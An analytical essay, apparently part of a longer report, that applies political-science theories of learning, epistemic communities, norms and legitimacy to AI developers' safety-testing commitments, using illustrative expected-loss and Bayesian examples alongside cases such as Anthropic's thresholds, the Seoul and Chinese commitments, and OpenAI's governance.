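Political scientists call a group of experts that supplies such ideas an epistemic community. The usual definition comes from *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy. It describes a network of professionals with recognised expertise in an area and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a common policy aim. The first two of these separate epistemic communities from other groups:

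| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principles** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principles** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and their coalitions |

Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. In the management of whaling, for instance, whale scientists formed an epistemic community, while whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners were interest groups.

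Leaders turn to such experts when they don't understand the processes they have to manage. In the 1980s, governments had to decide what to do about an invisible layer of ozone miles above the ground, and their usual political rules of thumb were of little help. Following the philosopher Jon Elster, Haas adds that decision-makers can often list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. If so, experts may give a developer an estimate where it had none, rather than just correct an existing one from 2 percent to 6.

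Expert knowledge covers only some of the beliefs that shape what a developer thinks is in its interest. An expert on viruses can help a developer judge how its model could be misused, but has no special insight into whether a rival will delay its launch. Haas explicitly distinguishes guesses about others' intentions from the technical knowledge that epistemic communities provide.

Leaders also consult experts for political reasons. They may want support for a policy they have already chosen, or somebody to blame if it fails. They may cite the experts' uncertainty to justify a "wait and watch" policy and leave the problem to their successors. Haas argues that experts consulted for such reasons still sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders did not intend. This is more likely when experts hold posts inside the organisation, because their influence then outlasts the crisis that brought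 them in.

The same article describes limits to the theory. The balance of power strongly affects how far governments follow expert advice. In a study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, the political scientist John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only in areas removed from political conflict. AI companies are now at the centre of political conflict, which makes them a hard case for the theory.

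### Learning about means and ends

The political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished simple learning, in which an actor finds better means to its goals, from complex learning, in which its deeper goals also change. Weak cognitivists allow for both, and Haas writes that new knowledge may lead a state to pursue "entirely new objectives". So it is misleading to say that norms that work through knowledge change "only beliefs".

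How much an actor's interests change depends on which goals it gives up. A developer may want to launch first to win customers, to win customers to earn revenue, and to earn revenue to pay for the research its founders care about. Finding a better filter against misuse changes only its means. If its leaders learn that launching first does little for revenue in the long run, they may drop a goal around which they have organised the whole company. That goes well beyond simple learning, although launching first was a derived interest, held for the sake of customers and revenue.

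A belief can also bring out a fundamental interest that an actor already had. In the testing example, only a change in the developer's wants could move w, the weight it gives to testing for its own sake. That is too simple for a developer that already cares about strangers, because its w then depends on how likely it thinks harm is. It can be written as

w = c × p × D

where p is the chance of an accident, D the damage to other people, and c how much the developer minds a dollar of their losses compared with a dollar of its own. Suppose D is $10 billion and c is 0.1, and shared test results raise p from 2 to 4 percent. The developer's own expected loss rises from $40 million to $80 million, which is still less than the $100 million cost of waiting. A developer that cares only about profit (with c at zero) therefore releases the model anyway. For the developer with some concern for others,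 w also rises from $20 million to $40 million. Its total goes from $60 million to $120 million, so it waits.

The company's concern for others, c, did not change. But an outsider would see the company start to act on a danger to the public that it had previously accepted, and could easily conclude that it had come to care more about others.

Other scholars define learning more narrowly. In *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, Bar-Siman-Tov follows the political scientist Ernst Haas in separating learning from adaptation. An actor adapts when it changes its behaviour in response to events without questioning its values or its beliefs about causes. For example, a developer has adapted if it adds a test because a new law requires one. It has learned if it now thinks the danger is greater or is more confident in what it already believed.

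Leaders can learn from experience without changing policy. Bar-Siman-Tov describes a process, adapted from the political scientist Jack Levy, that can fail at several points. Leaders interpret some experience and revise their beliefs. They then have to conclude that their objectives require a new policy, decide to adopt it despite the obstacles, and win enough support inside the organisation to carry it out. Even if a safety researcher convinces the chief executive, the later steps can still fail.

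### Did the Soviet leadership learn?

The change in Soviet security policy in the 1980s is a standard case of learning by a government, and it shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from need. In 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on reducing their conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet side denied that it had more troops and tanks, and refused inspections that would have settled the question. The talks ended in 1987 without an agreement. New talks opened in March 1989 and by November 1990 had produced a treaty that required inspections and the larger Soviet-side cuts NATO had always demanded.

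Hasenclever and colleagues trace the difference largely to what Mikhail Gorbachev's government called "new thinking". Soviet doctrine had held that capitalist states were inherently aggressive, but the new leaders stopped believing this. They also came to see that a large offensive army frightened NATO into arming itself further, which left the Soviet Union less secure. They concluded that the Soviet Union could be secure only if its opponents were too, and that its forces should be no larger than "reasonable sufficiency" required. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen found that some of these ideas came from American supporters of arms control and from West European peace researchers and left-of-centre parties, who were in contact with reformers in Soviet institutes.

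Gorbachev also had strong material reasons to change course. The Soviet economy was in crisis, and domestic reform required better relations with the West. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, so the Soviet Union no longer needed the ability to invade Western Europe as a deterrent. Hasenclever and colleagues acknowledge these reasons and consider the new policy rational for a leader who wanted to halt his country's decline.

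Economic trouble probably explains why the Soviet leaders wanted a change better than it explains the change they chose. They could have saved money by cutting their army quietly while still refusing inspections and treating NATO as a permanent threat. The new ideas explain the inspections and the leaders' willingness to give up more than the other side. The leaders came to believe that military superiority was a bad way to get a secure and powerful state, but this doesn't show that they stopped wanting one.

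### Who are the experts on AI risk?

The nearest thing to an epistemic community for AI safety is a loose network of researchers at universities, government institutes, organisations such as METR and the developers. They broadly agree that very capable models could contribute to a catastrophe, that ignoring this risk would be wrong, and that developers should test for dangerous abilities before release. They differ widely on how likely the worst outcomes are, and they have no settled standards for what a test result proves. Such standards are one of the four things an epistemic community is supposed to share.

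An epistemic community can be influential even when its members disagree. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, although it was a collection of factions with some common ground against shared rivals. The members also do not all have to be academic scientists. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes research for focusing too narrowly on scientists, when the concept covers professional networks in general.

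More unusually, many of the leading experts work for the companies they are supposed to inform. They have quick access to decisions and to models that outsiders can't examine, but they also have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the company's success. Haas warns that a shared faith in scientific method does not protect experts in a bureaucracy from pressure by their employer, and this seems to apply at least as strongly to experts in a company.

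Organisations also share knowledge with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, collects the evidence on risks and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets developers compare safety methods. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results. The American and British AI safety institutes have also run joint tests. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish these tests from government statements that only announce a common aim (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

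Scientists in China and the West have issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior researchers. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, and was still ahead when they wrote. Most American papers in the field, however, have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments had much less contact, and held their first dialogue dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024.

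There are limits to what these groups can share. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons involves information that governments want to keep secret, so the findings most likely to alarm a rival may also be the hardest to share with it. Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour cooperation on verification methods and shared protocols, which reveal less.

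### Have findings changed what companies do?

A company's policy may match what experts recommend for reasons that have nothing to do with the experts. Yee (1996), in *The Causal Effects of Ideas on Policies*, examines a similar problem in research on public opinion. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that American policy moved in line with an earlier shift in opinion in 66 percent of their cases, and concluded that opinion was an important cause. Yee objects that a correlation cannot establish this, because something else may have caused both. A developer that publishes worrying test results and tightens its policy in the same month may have learned from the results, or it may have prepared both because a new law was about to take effect.

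Anthropic reports that some of its models came close to a threshold in its policy, and that its tests could not show whether they had crossed it. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, starting in May 2025. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

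This is decent evidence that test results can change what a company does, though it comes from the company itself. It is weaker evidence that the results changed what its leaders thought was in the company's interest. Anthropic had decided in 2023 how it would respond to such a result, so the test determined which part of its policy applied. Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost, so a modest change in belief would be enough to justify them. We can infer little from this case about what a company would do if the same finding called for a long and expensive delay. OpenAI's precautionary restrictions on Astra raise similar questions.

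Anthropic also learned from these tests that its thresholds did not work as it had expected. This contributed to its decision in February 2026 to promise less about what it would do alone. Learning does not always make developers more careful, and Bar-Siman-Tov, citing Nye, stresses that it need not have good results.

### Why the thresholds did not create agreement

Anthropic also intended its thresholds to change beliefs outside the company. If one of its models proved able to help produce a biological weapon from start to finish, the company would put its own safeguards in place and take the evidence to other companies and governments. It hoped that they would see the danger and act together. Its plan relied on joint action for the most demanding safeguards, which it did not expect to manage alone. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the idea had mostly failed, "although there was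 some of this effect".

The main reason was that the results were ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, because a model with extensive biological knowledge may still not be much help to someone in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but it was also inconclusive. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

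Another invented example shows why results like these do not bring people's beliefs closer together. A model counts as dangerous here if releasing it without the two months of safety work would lead to the $2 billion accident. Waiting costs $100 million, so it pays when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent. Developer A initially thinks the chance is 30 percent, and developer B thinks it is 1 percent. They then see the model pass a quick test that 95 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones would pass. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, A should now think the chance is 34 percent and B 1.2 percent. They disagree as much as before, and only A waits because only A's estimate is above 5 percent.

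Now suppose the test were better and only 5 percent of harmless models could pass it. After a pass, A's estimate would be 89 percent and B's 16 percent. The estimates would still be far apart, but both would be above 5 percent, so A and B would both wait. Experts can therefore help developers agree on what to do even when the developers disagree about the size of the risk, if the tests separate dangerous models from harmless ones well enough.

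Uncertainty among leaders creates demand for experts, but the experts gain influence only if they are less uncertain than the leaders. The usual account of epistemic communities leaves out this condition. Anthropic says that its internal uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to act. It had no clear result for rivals to accept or reject.

But better tests might not have been enough. Anthropic also blames a political climate in which the American government had come to put competitiveness and growth first. A government with those priorities has a reason to treat an ambiguous result as grounds for waiting. It might have responded to a decisive result, but we can't tell from this episode whether it would have.

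### What did Chinese developers take from Seoul?

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares them with the promises a mostly Western group of companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier. In both, companies promise to search for severe threats by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul promises directly inspired the Chinese text.

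Identical wording is good evidence of imitation, but it does not show that the signatories had changed their minds about the risks, because a company can copy a promise without accepting the reasons for it. The organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before that summit, but only Zhipu AI signed there. The others may have learned more about the dangers by December, but by then they also had a Chinese document to sign.

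That document had official backing. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced it, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the effort. Singer notes that the same alliance had produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this had good reason to expect regulation and to want to influence it. It might sign to please the ministry even if it thought the risks were remote. Signing for such reasons would be a response to incentives, although there is no direct evidence of why any particular company signed.

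The differences between the two texts are also evidence against simple copying. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, meaning levels of risk that a company must not cross, and on the steps it will take if it comes close. The Chinese commitments leave these out and say more about the security of data and infrastructure and about open-source models, which Chinese companies often release. Singer suggests that the government, which wanted AI to help the economy, may have seen red lines as too restrictive. If so, the companies adopted the parts of the norm that fitted the government's existing priorities and dropped the part most likely to delay a launch. This fits imitation under official guidance better than a change in belief, because companies that had become convinced of a catastrophic risk would have had more reason to keep the red lines.

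Learning may still have played some part. Chinese scientists had joined Western colleagues in calling for guardrails, and Chinese officials can believe an idea that others came up with. Singer describes a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an international project before joining it, because ideas with Chinese roots have more lasting legitimacy there. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023. A government that had changed its view might therefore present its new position in much the same way as one that only wanted to appear to have changed.

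The companies' later conduct is better evidence than the text of their commitments, but the public record is incomplete. METR's count of published safety frameworks in December 2025 included none from mainland China, although Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI had promised to publish one under the Seoul commitments. Companies that signed only the Chinese commitments had not promised to set red lines, and they may test their models without publishing a framework, so the lack of one does not show that they broke their word.

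## How could a norm change what a developer wants?

A developer that cares only about profit and puts the chance of an accident at 2 percent will skip the two months of tests, because its expected loss is $40 million from an accident and $100 million from waiting. A fine or a worrying test result could change its decision. It would also wait if it cared enough about the people an accident would hurt. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage to others, c, the weight the developer gives a dollar of their losses relative to a dollar of its own, would have to rise from zero to more than 0.3. Weak cognitivists have little to say about how a company could come to care that much more about strangers, while strong cognitivists treat such changes as their main subject.

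Hasenclever and colleagues describe strong cognitivists as interested in social knowledge, meaning an actor's knowledge of norms and its understanding of itself and others. Strong cognitivists deny that an actor's identity and basic interests are fixed before it deals with anyone. They think actors that cooperate for long enough become less egoistic and start to respect each other's legitimate interests instead of only taking them into account. An actor may adopt a norm because it is useful and later follow it for its own sake, which political scientists call internalisation.

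### The actor as a player of roles

A judge who finds that her brother is a party to a case will normally hand the case to a colleague. She asks what a judge should do in that situation, rather than first estimating her chances of getting caught if she keeps the case.

March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, call this the logic of appropriateness. The actor recognises a type of situation and follows the rule that fits its role. Under the logic of consequences, the actor instead predicts the result of each option and picks the one that best serves its preferences. A chief executive who follows the logic of appropriateness might hold back an untested model because responsible developers don't release such models, and might never consider the $40 million or the $100 million.

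The role may not favour safety. The same chief executive also runs a young company with investors, and may think that the head of such a company should move fast. Hasenclever and colleagues note that people acting in a role often have to choose between norms and have considerable leeway in applying them. The norms can also be terrible. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, observe that slavery depended on slaveholders and many other people believing it was appropriate.

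March and Olsen think that most actions involve both logics, and they describe four ways in which the two might be related:

| Relation between the logics | Possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The clearer logic wins | Leaders follow the testing rule because nobody can estimate the cost of an accident |
| One sets limits and the other settles details | Leaders take it for granted that they must test, then calculate how long to spend on it |
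| Experience turns calculation into rule-following | The company starts testing to please customers, and after many launches nobody asks whether it pays |
| Each is a special case of the other | The testing rule saves repeating an old calculation, or calculating profit is itself a rule for people in the role of manager |

The third possibility matters most here because it describes how a self-interested company could change. March and Olsen suggest that people come to rely less on calculation over time, while rule-following reinforces itself and passes to newcomers who never knew why the rule was adopted. But a habit is not quite the same as a new want, and a company that has stopped calculating may start again if the cost of testing suddenly triples.

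The political scientist Kjell Goldmann objects that individuals in an organisation may mostly follow one logic while the organisation as a whole mostly follows the other. For example, an engineer may run a test because that is what a conscientious test engineer does, while the company employs her because customers demand tests.

### Rules that create an activity

Strong cognitivists also claim that some rules do more than restrain actors. Ruggie's *What Makes the World Hang Together?* (1998) explains this with examples that draw on the philosopher John Searle. A rule about which side of the road to use is regulative because it governs driving, which people could already do before the rule existed. The rules of chess are constitutive because they define what counts as playing chess, so nobody could play it before they existed.

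Sovereignty works like chess in this respect. A government is sovereign partly because other governments recognise it. Strong cognitivists cite North and South Korea, which could have gained a lot from working together but achieved no lasting coordination while each refused to recognise the other.

Ruggie argues that rationalist models cannot explain constitutive rules. Economists built these models for markets, where they could take contracts and property for granted, and political scientists borrowed the models without that background. The two-by-two games between developers A and B have the same limitation. They start with two companies that can each test or skip testing, and don't explain how such companies came to exist or why they have those options.

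Most AI safety norms look regulative, in that they govern an activity that can exist without them. Companies released language models before anyone expected them to test whether the models could help someone make biological weapons, and a company that skips the tests is still releasing a model. But a few things exist only because of the rules. For example, a model has "High" capability under OpenAI's framework only because the framework defines that category and the company has a procedure for applying it.

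The norm would become constitutive in a stronger sense if a company needed a safety framework to count as a serious AI developer. That does not seem to have happened. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI promised frameworks at Seoul and had published none by late 2025, yet customers and governments still regarded them as AI developers.

### Legitimacy

Strong cognitivists have proposed several ways an actor might come to feel bound by a norm. The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued that rules exert a "compliance pull" of their own, which grows with their legitimacy. Hasenclever and colleagues list his four sources of legitimacy. A rule has determinacy when its requirements are clear, and symbolic validation when ceremony and signs of authority surround it. It has adherence when it is linked to accepted procedures for making rules. Coherence, which matters most, is the rule's fit with the wider body of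 rules in its society.

The norm of testing models for dangerous abilities is probably coherent, since makers of medicines and aircraft have long had to test their products. Governments also gave it some ceremonial backing at the summits in Seoul and Paris. But many frameworks are too vague to be determinate, and each company writes and approves its own, so the norm does badly on adherence. Under Franck's theory, its pull on developers should therefore be fairly weak.

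Louis Henkin, another legal scholar, had earlier explained why states feel this pull. A state cannot be sovereign without an international society that recognises it, so it needs to belong to that society whatever else it wants, and membership requires respecting the rules. This argument does not transfer well to AI, because a developer exists under company law and would still exist if every safety framework disappeared.

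### Cooperation that changes the partners

In articles from 1992 and 1994, the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that cooperation can change what the partners want. Egoists begin to cooperate because it benefits them. With repetition, each comes to expect cooperation from the others and gets used to acting as a partner. Each then revises its idea of who it is and begins to count the others' legitimate interests among its own. Eventually they cooperate even when a pure egoist would cheat.

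The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how large this change would have to be. Each developer got 3 if both tested and 1 if both skipped, while a developer that skipped alone got 4 and left its rival with 0. Suppose A now adds a fraction k of B's payoff to its own. If B tests, A gets 3 + 3k from testing and 4 from skipping. If B skips, A gets 4k from testing and 1 + k from skipping. In both cases, testing is better for A once k is above one third, so A would test even without the threat of a fine or any trust that B will test too.

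Wendt applied the idea to Western Europe after the Cold War. Realists, who explain politics mainly by power, expected the old rivalries to return. Wendt thought that decades of cooperation had changed what these countries wanted, so that they no longer had a fixed interest in abandoning collective security whenever they could gain by it.

AI developers have had much less practice at cooperating. They share some safety methods and test results, but they spend most of their time competing. The theory also has a problem when applied to companies, because two developers that cared about each other's profits might test more carefully, or they might agree to keep prices high. The safety norm is supposed to protect the public, and a developer can care about its rival (k) without caring about the public (c).

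### Persuasion and the spread of a norm

Thomas Risse, who earlier traced the Western sources of Soviet "new thinking" as Thomas Risse-Kappen, emphasises the role of argument in changing what people want. He draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas to distinguish arguing from bargaining. Bargainers use threats and promises to get more of what they already want, whereas people who argue in Risse's sense give reasons and are prepared to change their minds, including about what they should want.

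A researcher who convinces her chief executive that the chance of an accident is 6 percent has changed his belief about the risk. She changes what he wants if she convinces him that the company has no right to impose even a 2 percent risk on people who never agreed to it. She could do both in one conversation. Finnemore and Sikkink make a similar distinction when they write that people who promote norms may use facts, but ultimately want to challenge whether a practice is good. Persuasion of this kind works only if the listener is open to it, and a chief executive with a launch date and a large shareholding may not be.

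Finnemore and Sikkink place persuasion at the start of a three-stage "life cycle":

| Stage | Who acts | Usual motives | Main process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, who campaign for a new standard | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | Early adopters and those who follow them | Conformity, legitimacy, self-esteem | Imitation and social pressure |
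| Internalisation | Nearly everyone in the group | People take the norm for granted | Public debate about it ends |

Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty countries had adopted it by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, and all of them did so under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. About 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years, some without any such pressure. They suggest that a norm rarely reaches this tipping point before about a third of states accept it. Which states accept it also matters, because some norms cannot achieve their purpose without particular countries.

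The AI safety norm fits the first two stages quite well. METR and Anthropic acted as norm entrepreneurs in 2023, and seven of the twelve developers with frameworks published their first within about two weeks in February 2025. But a cascade is weak evidence that developers' wants have changed, since companies that wanted only to look respectable would have done the same. The third stage is some way off. Few people now debate whether women should vote, but AI developers and governments still argue about how much testing is enough.

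The tipping point is also hard to apply to so few companies. Four of twelve companies would make up the required third, but one leading developer that refuses to test could still defeat much of the norm's purpose.

### Can rationalism include strong cognitivism?

Hasenclever and colleagues accept weak cognitivism as an earlier step in a rationalist explanation but give two reasons why strong cognitivism does not fit in the same way.

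One obstacle concerns method. Many rationalists look for general causes of behaviour that they can observe and test. Some strong cognitivists object that a norm has to be understood through what it means to the people who follow it. Hasenclever and colleagues consider this the smaller obstacle. Wendt and others accept ordinary empirical research, and rationalists who study ideas admit that they have to interpret those ideas.

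The larger obstacle is that the two sides disagree about what an actor is. Rationalists study actors who already have preferences and interact to get what they want. Strong cognitivists think the interaction helps form the actors themselves. The game with k shows why this disagreement is hard to resolve. A rationalist can easily set k at one half and work out that both developers will test. But if each round of testing also changes k, predicting next year's choice requires a theory of how cooperation changes preferences, which rationalism lacks.

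Ruggie largely agrees that the gap is real, although he wants political scientists to use both approaches. He is also dissatisfied with weak cognitivism, and criticises Goldstein and Keohane because the people in their account are already fully formed and only need help solving problems. Goldstein and Keohane pay little attention to world views, the type of idea most closely tied to identity, because all their cases come from a setting already shaped by modern Western thought.

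Finnemore and Sikkink offer the most direct reply to the claim that calculation and moral commitment cannot be combined. They point to "strategic social construction", in which people plan rationally to change what others want or how they see themselves. Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross after seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino, had to persuade military commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. He and his colleagues argued that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Their campaign involved both calculation and moral commitment, and an explanation that left out either would be incomplete. Anthropic's "race to the top" could be another case, if the company hoped to change its rivals' values as well as their incentives.

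March and Olsen's third relation also puts the two logics in a sequence, with calculation turning into rule-following. This sequence seems similar to the causal chain that Hasenclever and colleagues allow for weak cognitivism.

These replies show that one explanation can use both kinds of motive, but not that a single theory supports it. That objection may not matter much for one launch decision, because a developer's wants will hardly change in two months, and an analyst can ask where they came from and then treat them as fixed. The objection is much stronger over ten years of repeated launches.

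### Too little stability or too much

Hasenclever and colleagues also compare how well each approach explains why regimes last. They think rationalists underestimate how stable regimes are and strong cognitivists overestimate it. If states were as attached to international society as strong cognitivism requires, they would break its rules much less often.

Hasenclever and colleagues cite critics who say that international institutions are too thin to shape what states want, and that many norms are so vague that a clever advocate could use them to justify almost any policy. Wendt leaves open when actors will follow their roles and when they will rebel against them. Hasenclever and colleagues suspect that his theory is mostly about what international politics might become.

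In a third view, the liberal value approach, some actors hold values for their own sake but get them from their own societies, not from the regime they share. A regime lasts, on this account, when its members' values overlap enough to support it. The Nordic countries, for example, have strong welfare states at home and kept their promise to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid while other countries broke theirs.

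The approach uses the sociologist Max Weber's idea of value-rational action. A value-rational actor responds only weakly to the cost of keeping its values. Suppose the cost of waiting two months rises from $100 million to $300 million. The tests are worth $120 million to a calculating developer with c at 0.4, so it waits at the lower cost but releases the model at the higher one. A value-rational developer waits in both cases.

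Even such an actor will sometimes set a value aside. Hasenclever and colleagues think this is likely when the actor can achieve nothing alone and the others refuse to join in, or when keeping the value may threaten the actor's survival. They insist that the actor is then following a principle, such as "ought implies can", rather than weighing costs and benefits.

For AI, this approach suggests that the safety norm will last at some developers and break easily at others, depending on what each already valued. That seems more realistic than expecting it to affect all of them equally. But the two exceptions create a serious problem, because a developer in a race can nearly always say that stopping alone would be pointless or that falling behind would destroy the company. A developer that cared only about profit would give the same excuses. Hasenclever and colleagues admit that it is hard to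 tell principle from self-interest without studies of how actors justify breaking agreements.

### Are companies enough like states?

Most of these theories are about governments, and AI developers differ from governments in several ways, including their youth. Wendt's European example rests on decades of cooperation, while the companies' shared norms date from 2023. If cooperation changes identities slowly, it has hardly had time to change the developers' identities.

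AI developers are also few, which could help or hurt a norm. In a group of twelve, everyone can notice who has not joined, and the leaders can meet and argue in person. But the norm also depends heavily on individuals, and one change of chief executive could undo it.

The biggest difference between states and AI developers is probably that developers need investors, who can sell their shares or replace the company's leaders if growth is disappointing. A developer whose leaders come to care more about strangers still has to raise billions of dollars from people who may not, so the company may be unable to act on what its leaders now want.

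In other respects the theory should fit companies better than it fits states. Critics complain that strong cognitivists took ideas meant for close-knit societies and applied them to the much looser world of states. AI companies and their staff are part of close-knit societies, with courts, professions and a press. March and Olsen studied organisations, so applying their two logics to a company is closer to their field than applying them to the international system.

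### Founders, recruits and professional standing

The founders of several developers cared about safety before there was a shared norm. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit to make sure advanced AI benefits humanity. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and made safety its declared purpose. The norms of 2023 and 2024 cannot have created these preferences. If anything, the founders helped create the norms, as the liberal value approach predicts.

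The founders' concern also came from somewhere. Researchers and writers had discussed the dangers of advanced AI for years, and some founders belonged to those circles. Strong cognitivism may therefore be right about how these people came to care, while being wrong that the regime among companies did the work. (A mission statement also attracts recruits and donors, so it is weak evidence of what founders want.)

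Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provide a better test. They were large businesses with other purposes long before they signed the commitments at Seoul. If their leaders now value safety testing for its own sake, the shared norm is a plausible cause. But the companies also had commercial and political reasons to publish a framework, so we can't tell from its publication which reasons mattered.

Hiring can change a company's priorities without changing anybody's mind. Suppose 30 of a developer's 100 employees would refuse to release an untested model, and it hires another 100, of whom 60 would also refuse. The share rises from 30 to 45 percent. The norm may have helped to attract the new employees, but they already had this preference when they arrived. The norm would change what employees want only if people who were indifferent to testing when they joined came to care about it after working there.

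People who change jobs carry norms with them. Anthropic's founders brought ideas about safety from OpenAI, and so did Amanda Askell, who was lead author on the 2019 article on responsible AI development and later joined Anthropic. A company that hires such a person gets a concern for safety from outside, though the person has usually held it for a long time. Strong cognitivists could still argue that these people formed their views in a professional community that extends across companies, which would make the community more important than any agreement between employers.

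Professional standing could work in the same way, because people often learn during their training what a good member of their profession does. Professions can block norms as well as spread them. Finnemore and Sikkink report that economists at the World Bank resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the benefits. Ecologists got their norms adopted in the clean-up of the Mediterranean, partly because governments created new agencies and staffed them with like-minded ecologists.

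AI researchers don't need a licence, so no professional body can bar them from working. They care what their peers think, but those peers also admire the people who build the most capable models. Researchers' training may favour the parts of safety that a test can measure. De, Lima and Zou (2026) note in *What is Safety?* that most work on AI safety has treated it as a technical problem, and that this can hide its social and political side.

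### Ownership that is meant to fix a purpose

Founders who already care about safety may worry that investors will later push it aside. Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to prevent this. The trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees hold no direct stake in Anthropic.

Founders can also keep control themselves by holding shares with extra votes. Such shares protect whatever the founders want without giving anyone a new preference. If the founders come to prefer growth to caution, the shares will protect that preference instead.

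The trust is closer to what strong cognitivists describe. A trustee takes on a role with a stated purpose and has no direct shareholding that could conflict with it. Someone who began with no strong views about AI might come to care about safety by doing the job. But the trust's powers can be amended. And although a later trustee's preference might come from the institution, the founders designed that institution to serve a preference they already had.

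March and Olsen call history "efficient" when competition quickly removes organisations that don't suit their environment. Under those conditions, a developer with a costly purpose would either drop it or fail. When history is "inefficient", the arrangements an organisation was founded with can last long after conditions have changed.

OpenAI's record contains some of each. It needed capital, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In 2025 it removed the cap and turned this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but gave up that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions,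 the directors are supposed to consider only the mission.

The founders' purpose thus survived in part, with some help from outside officials. They relied on charity law, which is much older than any norm about AI. It would be a mistake to credit the survival of OpenAI's mission to AI developers' expectations of one another.

### Safety talk as a source of authority

Critics doubt that a company's statements about safety reveal any concern for safety. De and colleagues studied 75 public safety documents from three AI chatbot companies to see how their language assigns authority and responsibility. They found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who is accountable. The companies present internal committees as a form of governance and call for regulation selectively. They also describe risks as broad and urgent, which makes their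 own monitoring and testing appear necessary.

On this reading, developers gain power by talking about safety. The companies that build the technology also define what counts as safe, and policymakers and researchers may adopt their definition. De and colleagues argue that this makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. A developer could then embrace the safety norm enthusiastically because it wants authority, without becoming more concerned about strangers.

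The study is good evidence of how companies present themselves but much weaker evidence of their motives, because a sincere company and a cynical one could publish nearly the same document. Founders who truly feared a catastrophe would also describe the risk as urgent.

Defenders of norms also reply that even insincere talk can constrain the speaker. A developer that justifies a delay by appealing to safety leads staff, customers and officials to expect the same next time. If it later releases an untested model, they can cite its earlier statements against it. Something similar happened in American policy on missile defence. Hasenclever and colleagues describe how officials and lobbyists who wanted to get around the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty tried to show that the Soviet Union had broken it first, apparently because they saw no other way to justify their plan. The United States kept to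 the treaty in that dispute, although it withdrew in 2002.

At first, this sort of binding works through incentives. The developer wants to avoid embarrassment, and in California a materially false statement about following its framework can now bring a fine. What the developer wants may change later. Some recruits will have joined because they believed the talk, and they may rise to positions where they can act on that belief. Leaders who have defended a principle in public for years may also come to believe in it. Both are plausible ways for strategic talk to become sincere commitment, but neither is certain. De and colleagues could answer that the company still chooses the definition of safety that binds it.

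## How could one tell which of these is at work?

A developer may finish its two months of tests because it fears a fine, because it has learned that accidents are more likely than it thought, or because it has come to care about the people an accident would hurt. Its behaviour looks the same from outside in all three cases, and its published reasons help little. An observer therefore has to find situations in which the three explanations predict different behaviour.

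### Four ways to reach the same decision

Suppose a safety rule requires the tests, and the developer would gain g by breaking the rule. It does so when

g > q × R + d × L + w

where q is the chance that someone detects the breach, R the penalty if they do, d the chance of a catastrophe that the developer believes its own breach would add, L its loss from a catastrophe, and w the weight it puts on keeping the rule for its own sake.

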